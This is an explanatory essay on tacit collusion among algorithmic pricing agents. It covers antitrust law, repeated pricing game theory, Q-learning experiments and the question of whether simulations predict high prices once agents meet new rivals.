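# Can market simulations predict collusion among pricing algorithms before they are deployed?

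## Tacit collusion and how a simulated market measures it

In algorithmic pricing, software sets the prices a firm charges. Airlines and hotels have relied on it for decades, and online shops and petrol stations adopted it later. Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, cite a European Commission inquiry which found that most online retailers track their competitors' prices, and that two thirds of those use software to do it. Much of this software follows hand-written rules, such as matching the cheapest rival down to a fixed floor. A pricing agent sets a firm's prices on its own. It may be a reinforcement learner, which finds out by trial and error which prices are profitable, or a language model that the firm has told in ordinary words to earn as much as it can.

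The worry about such agents is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by reacting to one another, without any agreement or communication. The usual example is two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, where each owner can see the other's prices. If one station cuts its price, it wins customers for perhaps an hour, until the other matches the cut. Both then sell about as much as before at a lower margin. Two owners who foresee this may keep their prices high for years without ever speaking to each other.

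Pricing agents in simulated markets often arrive at high prices too, without being told to. A pre-deployment test (also called a sandbox test) therefore runs the agent in a simulated market before it sets real prices, to see whether prices rise.

### Why the law mostly leaves tacit collusion alone

Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in the United States, the European Union and Britain, but tacit collusion usually is not. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process, "not in itself unlawful", by which the few firms in a concentrated market may in effect share monopoly power because each recognises how far its profits depend on the others' prices. Article 101 of the EU treaty applies only where there is an agreement, a decision by an association of firms, or a "concerted practice", which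 the European Commission defines in its 2023 guidelines as firms knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation. A firm may therefore watch its rivals and adapt to what they do, but it may not contact them, directly or through somebody else.

The legal difference between tacit collusion and conspiracy decided a lawsuit over text-message prices. Customers sued four American phone companies that had raised the price of a single text while the cost of carrying it fell. Their best evidence was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called the latest increase "colusive" [sic]. Posner (2015), writing for a federal appeals court in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, ruled against the customers because the email fitted tacit collusion at least as well as a conspiracy, and only a conspiracy would have broken the law.

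Posner also defended the rule. Every seller has to set a price, and when a few sellers offer the same standard product, each may work out the price that is best for all of them. If that were an offence, a seller could be safe only by proving that its price just covered its costs, and courts would become price regulators like those that once supervised public utilities. A new entrant that charged the going rate would be guilty of tacit collusion from its first day, which would discourage entry into the markets that need it. Posner cites an opposing view from Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor who argued in a 2013 book that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, should cover tacit collusion.

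The law has also tolerated tacit collusion because people are believed to be bad at it. In *Brooke Group* the Supreme Court compared tacit coordination to a minuet "most difficult to compose and to perform", since firms that cannot talk must read ambiguous signals from one another's prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that software removes this difficulty and therefore the reason for leniency. This is only partly right, because a court would still have to tell a firm what price to charge, which was Posner's practical objection.

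Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns that advanced systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate even though no human intended it. An investigator would then find no incriminating email, and there might be no offence to charge. Nazzini and Henderson note that lawyers disagree on whether US and EU rules cover such conduct. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) mentions another route, the market investigation, in which the authority may remedy coordination without showing that the firms had any common understanding. But a market investigation starts only when a market already has a problem. If a test could predict high prices, an authority or the firm could change the agent before any customer paid them.

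### The repeated pricing game

The usual simulated market is a repeated pricing game. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used it for the best-known experiment in the field, in which simple learning agents reached high prices. Later experiments with language models use almost the same market.

In each period, all firms choose their prices at the same time. A demand formula turns the prices into sales, and each firm collects its profit. Every firm then sees what the others charged and can take it into account in the next period. This last step makes tacit collusion possible, because a firm that sees a rival's price cut can respond to it.

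The demand formula is the logit, which economists also fit to data from real industries. With $n$ firms, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \beta\,\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{a_0/\mu}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}}$$

where $p_i$ is its price, $a_i$ the quality of its product and $\beta$ the size of the market. The term with $a_0$ stands for the outside option, which is to buy from none of these firms. A firm's share of the market therefore grows with its quality and shrinks with its price. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products are in customers' eyes. As $\mu$ falls towards zero the products become closer substitutes, until in the limit the smallest price difference moves every customer. With a cost of $c_i$ per unit, profit is

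$$\pi_i=(p_i-c_i)\,q_i .$$

Two prices serve as landmarks. At the competitive price, or Nash price, no firm can gain by changing its own price alone in a single period. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. For identical firms, a little calculus gives both in a form that shows where they part:

$$p^N-c=\frac{\mu}{1-s}\qquad\qquad p^M-c=\frac{\mu}{s_0}$$

Here $s$ is one firm's share of the market and $s_0$ is the share of customers who buy from nobody. When a firm acting alone raises its price, it loses some customers to its rival and others who stop buying. Firms acting as one lose only the customers who stop buying, so they charge more.

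Profit gain, which some papers call the collusion index, places the observed average profit per firm, $\bar\pi$, between the two landmarks:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

It is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level.

Suppose two firms each have quality 2 and cost 1, $\mu$ is 0.25, the outside option is 0 and the market size is 100. The competitive price is about 1.473, and any higher price is supracompetitive, whatever caused it. Each firm earns 22.30 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price, which is about 1.925. If both charge 1.70, each sells about 43.5 units at a margin of 0.70 and earns 30.42, so the profit gain is (30.42 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), or about 0.71.

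Profit gain measures what firms earn, which is only loosely tied to what customers pay. If both firms in the example charged 2.35, which is above the monopoly price, they would lose so many customers that each would earn about 22.30, the same as under competition. The profit gain would then be zero even though prices were 60 per cent above the competitive level. Language models did this in one of the experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, charging 2.068 on average, well above the monopoly price, for a profit gain of 0.013. Small positive values can also mislead. Calvano and colleagues let their agents choose from only 15 prices, none of which was exactly the competitive one, so agents that settled on the nearest price above it would already have shown a profit gain of about 0.12.

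### Why a profitable price cut may not be worth making

If both firms charge 1.70 and one cuts its price to 1.60, it earns 32.05 that period instead of 30.42, while its rival's earnings drop to 25.06. In a game that lasted one period, the firms would therefore keep undercutting each other until their prices reached 1.473.

Repeated competition can make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose each firm charges 1.70 as long as the other does, but switches permanently to the competitive price after any cut. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. A cut now brings in an extra 1.63 once and costs the firm 8.12 in every later period. A much milder rule would also deter cuts, since even one period of competitive prices costs about five times what the cut gains. The threat is believable because once both firms charge the competitive price, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so neither gives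 up profit by carrying out the punishment. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits this account of price wars, and of how fear of them deters price cuts, to a line of economists that begins with George Stigler in 1964.

How much the future counts depends on the discount factor $\delta$, the value today of one unit of profit next period. If $\pi$ is a firm's profit at the shared high price and $\pi^D$ the most it can make in one period by undercutting, the grim trigger holds when

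$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

The same two firms give these figures for four shared prices:

| Price both charge | Profit of each | Profit gain | Most tempting cut | Profit in the period of the cut | Smallest sufficient $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 27.25 | 0.43 | to 1.53 | 27.77 | 0.10 |
| 1.70 | 30.42 | 0.71 | to 1.57 | 32.14 | 0.17 |
| 1.80 | 32.66 | 0.90 | to 1.61 | 36.36 | 0.26 |
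| 1.925 | 33.75 | 1.00 | to 1.66 | 41.17 | 0.39 |

The last figure agrees with Calvano and colleagues, who put the threshold for the monopoly price at about 40 per cent. A firm that reprices every day, at any ordinary rate of interest, has a discount factor above 0.999, well above these thresholds. So the need for patience rules out none of the prices in the table, nor any in between, and firms can sustain many unequal pairs of prices by similar threats. Charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium. This illustrates what game theorists call the folk theorem, which says that a wide range of payoffs can be stable if players are patient enough (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*).

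We can therefore use theory to work out which prices could last, but it can predict almost nothing about which will arise. People also find tacit collusion hard partly because so many prices are possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, there is only one way to cooperate, whereas two firms that cannot talk must converge on the same high price out of many. Which price they reach, if any, depends on how they learn and what they expect of each other, and a simulation of that process might show the result.

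### A high price does not prove collusion

Economists tend to reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues take this definition from the economist Joseph Harrington and say that high prices alone don't prove collusion. Their example is an experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak (2008), in which learning agents chose how much to produce and settled on less than the competitive quantity, which pushes prices up. In control runs, agents that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, and so could neither punish a rival nor be deterred by punishment, produced even less, most likely because they had learned badly.

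The difference matters for a forecast. An agent that overcharges by mistake loses money, so its owner has every reason to replace it, and the high price seen in the test may never appear in the market or may not last. If the high price is the best reply to what the rival does, nobody has a reason to change it.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that pricing algorithms can also reach collusive prices without threats or mistakes. In its model, one seller commits to a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one that in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. It can do well by drawing prices at random from a fixed distribution. Because it ignores the first seller's prices, it cannot be threatening to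 respond to them, yet both sellers earn a substantial fraction of monopoly revenue. In one version of the result, neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm, so neither is making a mistake. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) shows that two short-sighted firms can also reach collusive prices when they choose and update their pricing algorithms independently.

These results count against the statement in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* that supracompetitive profits are achievable only with collusion. They also limit what a test can look for. The natural way to find a punishment scheme is to force one agent to cut its price and watch whether the other retaliates. This test would miss the learning firms described in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), which keep prices high with no punishment at all. Customers pay the same in either case, so an authority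 may well care more about the price than the mechanism. The literature uses the term "collusion" loosely, so it is worth checking what each paper means by it. For example, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against conflating high algorithmic prices with collusion but then uses "algorithmic collusion" for both.

### What a simulation might forecast

People who ask whether simulations can predict collusion may have any of three forecasts in mind, and they are not equally hard.

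The most modest forecast is whether prices will exceed the competitive level at all. This is easy to check in a simulation, because whoever built the market wrote the demand formula and can compute the competitive price exactly. In a real market nobody knows the demand formula, so the competitive price has to be estimated, and it may be hard to say afterwards whether prices exceeded it.

Forecasting how far prices will rise requires much more, because the answer depends on the market as well as on the agents. Suppose a test with $\mu$ at 0.25 ends with a profit gain of 0.71, which in the worked example means a price of 1.70, or 15 per cent above the competitive one. Suppose also that the agents would reach the same profit gain in the real market, but customers there see the products as much closer substitutes, with $\mu$ at 0.05. The competitive price is then 1.10, and a profit gain of 0.71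 means a price of about 1.63, an overcharge of 48 per cent. The test would have predicted the agents' profit gain correctly, but the forecast overcharge would have been too low by a factor of three.

The remaining kind of forecast concerns which conditions raise or lower prices, such as a third seller, slower repricing, or a different instruction to the agent. It requires only a comparison between two simulated markets. If both simulations contain the same error about demand, they may still correctly show which market has higher prices, but the error may distort the comparison substantially if the condition being studied affects prices through demand. Knowing which option leads to lower prices is enough for many decisions. It is the main thing a firm needs to know when choosing between two versions of an agent, or an online marketplace when deciding how often its sellers may change their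 prices.

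## How Q-learning agents reach high prices in simulation

Most of the evidence that software can learn tacit collusion comes from Q-learning, a simple algorithm that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. It keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation and corrects these estimates by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues chose it because it has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, and because programs that play Go and chess at a superhuman level share its basic architecture. However, it learns slowly.

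### The table and the update rule

In the main experiment, each agent chooses from 15 prices and remembers only what the two firms charged in the last period. Each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of past prices is a "state". The table has a row for every state and a column for every price, so it has 3,375 cells. The cell $Q(s,a)$ holds the agent's estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price $a$ in state $s$ and pricing as well as possible afterwards.

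After each period the agent corrects the one cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the agent has just earned, $s'$ is the new state and $\delta$ is the discount factor. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets relative to the old estimate.

In the earlier example, with $\alpha$ at 0.15 and $\delta$ at 0.95, both firms charged 1.70 last period, and the value of charging 1.70 again is 560 in the agent's table. Both firms charge 1.70 again, and the agent earns 30.42. The state has not changed, so the bracket comes to 30.42 + 0.95 × 560 = 562.42, and the cell rises to 560.36. On another occasion, the agent cuts its price to 1.60. It earns more that period, 32.05, but it arrives in a state where its rival charges low prices and the best cell holds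 only 540. The bracket for the cut is 32.05 + 0.95 × 540 = 545.05. After enough trials of both prices, the agent will stay at 1.70, although nobody programmed it to expect retaliation.

An agent that always chose the price with the highest value would never try most of the cells in its table. So it sometimes picks a price at random, with probability $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$, which falls over time. Calvano and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ to 0.000004. At that rate the agent still picks at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 per cent after 500,000 and 2 per cent after a million. It visits each cell about 20 times through random picks alone.

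A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy under fairly mild conditions, but two Q-learners have no such guarantee because each keeps changing the other's environment. Researchers therefore have to run the simulation to see where it ends. Calvano and colleagues declared convergence once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all their sessions met this rule, after between 400,000 and several million periods. But by then random exploration has almost stopped, so an agent's preferred prices may be stable because it no longer tries the prices it has misjudged.

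### The experiment of 2020

Calvano and colleagues simulated the market from the worked example, with two identical firms. They tried every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 speeds of fading exploration, and ran 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. They then studied one combination closely, with a profit gain of 0.85. In 28 per cent of its sessions, both agents settled on the same constant price. In 37 per cent, they settled on constant but unequal prices, and in the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods.

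To find out whether the agents were simply making mistakes, the experimenters froze one agent's final strategy and computed the other's best reply to it. In half of the sessions, both agents were playing best replies. On average, an agent lost only 0.2 per cent of its discounted profit by not playing the best reply.

Tacit collusion requires agents to have memory and to value future profits. In simulations where the agents had no memory, or gave little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell close to the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce.

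In the best-known part of the experiment, the experimenters waited for the agents to converge, made one undercut its rival for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival cut its own price, a short price war followed, and in most cases prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and typically cost the agent that made it 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit.

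The most telling result came from small price cuts. In sessions where both agents charged 1.78, lowering one agent's price to 1.74 led both to charge about 1.55 in the next period. If the agents had merely been drifting back to their usual price after a disturbance, they would not have first moved further away from it. The agents never learned the grim trigger, probably because one random price during training would have locked both into low prices for a long time.

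| Change to the market or the agents | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| An extra seller that enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Price list extended down to just below cost | above 0.60 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 0.16 |
| No memory of past prices | a little above 0.12 |

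Unequal costs and random swings in demand lowered the profit gain only moderately. The figures for three and four sellers partly reflect poorer learning, since a third seller enlarges the table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, the profit gain rose to nearly 0.75.

### Firms that take turns

Calvano and colleagues had both firms set prices simultaneously, which competing programs rarely do. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had the firms take turns and also found collusion, as long as the agents had few prices to choose from. In Klein's simulation, the products were identical, so the cheaper seller took every customer, and each agent saw only its rival's current price.

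With seven possible prices, 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, 241 of them at the monopoly level. A forced price cut set off a downward spiral and then a recovery. In each run the price jumped back in one step, but the jumps came at different times, so the recovery looks gradual on a graph of the average. Averages over many runs can therefore show a pattern that no pair of agents follows.

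With 25 possible prices there were almost no equilibria. The agents undercut each other step by step until one of them jumped back to a high price, and then the undercutting began again. This pattern, called an Edgeworth cycle, has also been observed at petrol stations. The same agent always made the jump, and it earned less than its rival, which could wait and then undercut it. Average prices were still above the competitive level. But the choice between 7 and 25 prices, which a programmer might make for convenience, determined whether the simulation predicted a steady high price or a cycle.

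### High prices with no strategy behind them

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) removed everything that could support a punishment scheme and still found high prices. In their simplest market, two firms sell identical products that cost 2 to make, and the agents give no weight to future profits. Customers buy from the cheaper firm as long as it charges no more than 10. The competitive price is just above 2. Agents that updated only the estimated value of the price they had charged settled on prices well above the competitive level. Agents that also calculated what every other price would have earned against the same rival price soon lowered their prices to that level.

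An outdated estimate could keep the agents in the high-price runs from cutting their prices. Suppose both charge 8 and share the market, so that each earns 3. A price of 7.90 would win all the customers and earn 5.90. But if an agent tried 7.90 earlier, when its rival charged less, it sold nothing, and its table still holds that poor result. The agent therefore does not return to 7.90 and never corrects the estimate. An agent that updates its estimates for all prices every period soon corrects the one for 7.90 and makes the cut.

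Updating every price requires knowledge of demand, which a firm has only in part. Asker and colleagues argue that even a simple shopkeeper knows that a lower price does not reduce sales. A shop that sold ten units at a price of 7 would have sold at least ten at 6, so it can work out the least it would have earned at the lower price. Agents with this knowledge priced much closer to the competitive level, and it lowered prices far more than random experiments did. When agents had a memory and cared about the future, even updating every price led to supracompetitive prices, though much lower ones than updating a single price. Asker and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the overcharge in such markets has nothing to do with punishment.

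Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that the cause was the way these agents explored. The agents of Asker and colleagues used optimistic initialisation rather than picking prices at random. The values in their tables started far too high, so each price they tried earned less than its value in the table. The agents then lowered that value and tried another price. This exploration stops once an agent finds a price that earns as much as its value in the table.

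The reply compared random exploration with optimistic starting values in a market with identical products, a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Agents without memory almost always settled on the lowest price above cost, about 1.07, when they explored at random. Their prices stayed far higher when they had optimistic starting values and no random exploration. The same difference appeared among agents that had memory but put little weight on future profits. When agents with memory explored at random and did value future profits, they reached more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits and punished rivals that were forced to cut prices. Calvano and colleagues call high prices "genuine" collusion when punishment sustains them and "spurious" when the agents have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

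This explains the difference well, but it also weakens one of the checks in their earlier paper. There, agents with high starting values and no random exploration learned "to collude almost perfectly", and the paper presented this as one sign that the result was robust. Since the same method can produce high prices where punishment is impossible, that profit gain is weak evidence of what strategy the agents learned. A forecaster also can't dismiss spurious collusion as a programming error that real firms would avoid. Random exploration means charging customers prices that the agent expects to be bad, and Asker and colleagues doubt that it is a practical remedy. An agent used by a real firm may explore as poorly as theirs did.

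### More exploration does not settle the matter

Abada and Lambin (2023) also found that imperfect exploration could explain outcomes that look collusive. They simulated learning agents that operated batteries in an electricity market and saw only past market prices and their own payoffs. The agents quickly reached such outcomes.

In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) worked out the argument for two Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents do not end up cooperating if they explore at a constant rate forever, but they may never learn to compete if exploration fades too quickly. This happens when both agents' Q-tables happen to assign cooperation a higher value than defection. Both then cooperate and earn high payoffs, while the random moves that would have revealed the mistake become rarer. In simulations of firms that choose quantities, where the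 agents did have memory, cooperation also fell as they explored more.

In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain tended to be highest when exploration was extensive. This seems to contradict the finding of Abada and colleagues, but the two experiments varied different things. Calvano and colleagues varied the length of the random phase, and exploration always faded to almost nothing by the end. Abada and colleagues raised the final exploration rate from 0.1 per cent to 1 and then 10 per cent.

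A rival that still makes one random move in ten also disrupts genuine collusion. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) held exploration constant at 10 per cent in a small pricing game and found much less collusion, even though collusive equilibria still existed at that rate. So when prices fall as exploration rises, researchers have to examine the agents' strategies to tell whether the high prices were mistakes or came from a working collusive scheme that the random moves disrupted.

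### Whether the price war proves punishment

Den Boer and colleagues allowed only two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price, so that they could examine every strategy. With two prices, an agent that remembers one period has only 16 strategies. Three of these form an equilibrium when both agents use the same one. The first always charges the competitive price, and the second is the grim trigger. The third, "win-stay, lose-shift", charges the monopoly price if both firms charged the same price in the last period and the competitive price otherwise.

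Of 1,000 simulations, 41 per cent ended with both agents playing win-stay, lose-shift, about 2 per cent with both playing the grim trigger, and about 4 per cent with both always charging the low price. The other 53 per cent did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both agents were charging the monopoly price about three quarters of the time, so roughly two fifths of the high prices occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

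Den Boer and colleagues also built an example in which a forced price cut gives a misleading result. Firms A and B both charge the high price except after a period in which A alone charged the low one. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, which looks like punishment. But A never reacts to a cut by B. B could undercut A in every period without consequence, so its high price is a mistake. An experimenter would notice this by forcing a cut on each firm in turn.

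The 2020 best-reply calculation would also detect it, and it answers much of this objection. When prices in that market are well above the competitive level, a small price cut always raises a firm's profit in the period when it makes the cut. If keeping the high price is still the best reply, the rival's later reaction must make the cut unprofitable overall. This must be true in the half of the sessions that ended in an exact equilibrium, where the profit gain averaged 0.85.

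In the other sessions, the agents' strategies were probably close to best responses. If both firms charged 1.80 and the rival never reacted, an agent would earn 36.36 by undercutting in every period but only 32.66 by keeping its price at 1.80, a loss of about 10 per cent. The actual loss averaged 0.2 per cent. Even so, the results with two prices show that Q-learners do not reliably find collusive strategies.

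Another criticism is that nearly all the prices available to the agents were supracompetitive. The 15 prices ran from 1.43 to 1.97, while the competitive price was 1.47. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that two agents picking from this list at random would earn 27.99 each on the scale of the worked example, a profit gain of 0.50 before either agent has learned anything. On a list centred on the competitive price, random pricing earns 22 per cent less than competitive pricing. The 2020 agents' profit gain rose well above 0.50 by the end of training, and it stayed above 0.60 when the list included prices below cost. But a test that measured profits early in training would mostly reflect the programmer's choice of prices.

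The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* is less dismissive than the 2022 draft, which found "no immediate reason for alarm". The journal version concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that do not matter to a firm. It also notes that the simulated rivals start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this.

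### Bandits and deep learners

A bandit algorithm keeps one running estimate for each price and ignores rivals' past prices, so it cannot learn to punish a rival for undercutting. Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, showed that its prices can still end up above the competitive level. This can happen when sales respond clearly to price, because two similar bandits then tend to run the same experiments at the same time. Each collects data on how a high price sells when its rival's price is also high, but little on what it would gain by undercutting. When random swings in sales hide much of the effect of a price change, long-run prices are competitive. Klein suspects that the high-price result may be fragile, because small changes to the payoffs destroyed a similar effect in an earlier model.

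Den Boer and colleagues tested a bandit algorithm called Exp3, which picks each price with a probability that grows with what the price has earned so far. They scored each agent on its discounted profits from the first period on, again with 0 for competition and 1 for monopoly. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. When Exp3 replaced one of them, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner scored 0.26. Two Exp3 agents scored 0.37 each. Each firm would therefore prefer Exp3 whatever its rival used, although both would earn less if both used it than if both used Q-learning.

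Nearly all the profit that counts at this discount factor comes in the first 85,000 periods. At the end of them the Q-learner was still choosing prices at random more than 70 per cent of the time, so Exp3 was mostly beating random prices. This result is a good reason not to train a Q-learner on real customers, but it is weaker evidence about a Q-learner that has finished training.

Deep reinforcement learners replace the table with a neural network, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. An actor-critic agent has two networks, one that chooses the price and one that estimates the value of that choice. In the simulations of Abada and colleagues, cooperation disappeared when actor-critic agents replaced Q-learners. It also disappeared with Exp3 and with Reinforce, a simpler method that adjusts the agent's pricing policy directly. Actor-critic agents also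 consistently earned more than Q-learners when the two competed.

More advanced agents can also learn to collude. Calvano and colleagues' 2023 reply cites work by Frick in which actor-critic agents learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learners do. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports that common objections to the idea that algorithms could collude in practice do not hold for slightly more complex algorithms, including one that learns to model the other agents' behaviour. In 2026, Bichler and colleagues compared standard learners more broadly in a round robin. Theory does identify one competitive case, in which prices fall if every seller uses a "no-swap-regret" algorithm. In the long run, such an algorithm could not have earned more by consistently replacing any price it used with another.

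### What a forecaster has to know about the learner

A forecaster therefore needs to know more than whether a firm uses "Q-learning" or "deep reinforcement learning". The forecast also depends on which estimates the agent updates after a sale, what values it starts from, how its exploration fades and whether it ever stops exploring, as well as its memory, discount factor and permitted prices. A firm can look up these details for its own agent but will seldom know them for a rival's.

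With these details, a few extra runs can show why a simulated price is high. Agents choosing at random from the 2020 price list would reach a profit gain of 0.50, so if a test on that list ends at 0.71, less than a third of that figure is due to learning. The tester can then retrain the agents without memory. If the price stays high, they have failed to learn to undercut, since without memory they can't punish anyone. If it falls to the competitive level, the agents' reactions to each other were probably keeping it high. Computing each agent's best reply to the other would confirm this.

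The two causes lead to different forecasts. A price that is high by mistake may not last, though it may survive for years if managers are content with their profits and don't look for a better program. Abada and colleagues suggest that choosing an overly simple algorithm might be a sign of tacit collusion. A price that rests on learned reactions is harder to undercut, but it depends on a rival with matching reactions. In these simulations, the two agents developed theirs together over hundreds of thousands of periods.

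## Whether trained agents keep colluding when they meet new rivals

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that two Q-learning agents need about 1.5 million rounds to settle on collusive prices in the 2020 experiment. A firm that changed its price once a day would take about 4,100 years to play that many rounds. At one change every 15 minutes, the pace of Amazon's repricing tool, it would take 43 years, and at one a minute just under three. The agents would charge random prices to real customers for much of that time. A firm would therefore probably train its agent offline against a simulated rival, then release it into a market where the other firms had trained theirs separately. The simulation's predictive value then depends on transfer, meaning whether behaviour learned in one market or against one rival continues in another.

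Newer methods learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), pairs of actor-critic agents trained for 50,000 periods, about six years at one price an hour. But their profit gain averaged only about 0.30 at the end, less than the 0.40 that random pricing would have earned. In 36 per cent of Frick's tests, an agent forced to undercut its rival gained nothing by doing so. The share was 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so the 36 per cent is weak evidence that the agents had learned to punish undercutting.

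Another method reached a profit gain above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months at one price an hour, but it charged high prices whatever its rival did. As Frick points out, firms may have less reason to train offline if agents can learn this quickly in the market itself. The agents would then face the rivals they had learned with, so a joint simulation would be the right test.

### Separating training from testing

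Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) objected in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that earlier experiments had measured prices only among agents that trained together. Machine-learning researchers normally judge a model on data it has not seen, and Eschenbaum and colleagues wanted pricing agents judged the same way. They describe each simulated market by a "context" that stays fixed during play. In their experiments, the context is the two firms' costs and the random seed that starts the learning process.

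Let $b_i^{k}$ be the pricing policy that firm $i$ learned in context $k$, let $-i$ stand for its rival, and let $\mathcal{M}_i$ be firm $i$'s profit gain when two policies meet in a market $G$. The usual experiment reports

$$\mathcal{M}_i\left(b_i^{k'},\,b_{-i}^{k'},\,G_{k'}\right),$$

where both policies come from the same training run. A firm about to launch an agent needs something closer to

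$$\mathcal{M}_i\left(b_i^{k'},\,b_{-i}^{k''},\,G_{k'''}\right),$$

where the rival learned somewhere else and the two meet for the first time in a third market.

Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners in the 2020 market, with 20 possible prices and eight levels of cost. Product quality rose with cost, which kept the competitive and monopoly profits the same at every cost level. Agents that had trained together reached average profit gains between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the level.

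The researchers then took one agent from each of two runs that differed only in their random seed, stopped both from learning, and let them compete. The profit gain fell to about zero and did not recover in further rounds. In other tests, the new rival also had a different cost from the old training partner, and the profit gain fell by 72 per cent on average, from about 0.80 to 0.22. The higher profit gains in these tests came from markets where the firm with the lower cost made large profits, so they reflect that firm's cost advantage more than shared high prices.

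The agents had overfitted to their training partners. Each agent has a table that lists the price to charge after each of the 400 possible combinations of past prices, and many different tables can support the same high price. Two pairs that had settled on an identical price reacted quite differently when the researchers forced one agent to cut its price. When an agent from one pair met an agent from the other, neither reacted in the way the other's strategy depended on. The researchers traced where two such mixed pairs would end up from every possible starting point. Each mixed pair had several possible long-run outcomes, none of which was the price both original pairs had settled on.

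### How quickly collusion comes back

Firms would probably let their agents keep learning after launch. When Eschenbaum and colleagues allowed this, without random exploration, profits started slightly above the competitive level and eventually recovered. In the markets where the rival's cost had changed, each firm's average profit gain returned to between 0.65 and 0.88.

The researchers consider this recovery too slow to matter in practice. But they counted a run as finished only when the agents' choices had not changed for 100,000 periods, and prices may have risen long before that. A similar exercise in the 2020 experiment suggests a shorter time. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that when Calvano and colleagues re-matched trained agents that were still learning, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over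 tens of thousands of periods.

Luo and colleagues estimate that collusion takes roughly 40,000 rounds to re-emerge in such studies. That is about 110 years if the agents set prices once a day, 14 months if they do so every 15 minutes, and four weeks if they do so every minute. So offline training against the wrong partner may still save most of the learning time, even if the agents lose nearly all their collusive profits at first.

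### Agents that see less of their rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained agents that saw only their own last price. In some markets, mainly those with higher costs, these agents still reached high profit gains, and they kept almost all of them against unfamiliar rivals. The researchers think this is because a smaller table forces an agent to learn simpler patterns, which depend less on one partner's behavior.

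An even simpler reason is that once such an agent stops learning, its next price depends only on its own last price, so from a given start it charges the same sequence of prices whoever the rival is. It therefore cannot punish a rival for undercutting it, and the rival would keep the extra customers. This makes the collusion that transfers best in these experiments also the easiest to exploit. When the agents kept learning in the new market, they did worse than with their frozen policies.

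Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, found the same pattern in a randomised experiment. Each agent set its prices using a Q-table, and only some agents could see their rival's prices. After training with a single partner, each agent met a new one. The profit gain fell by 0.33 among agents that could see rival prices and by only 0.02 among those that could not. But from 80 per cent of the starting points, an agent that could not see rival prices would have raised its profit immediately by making a moderate price cut, and its rival would not have responded.

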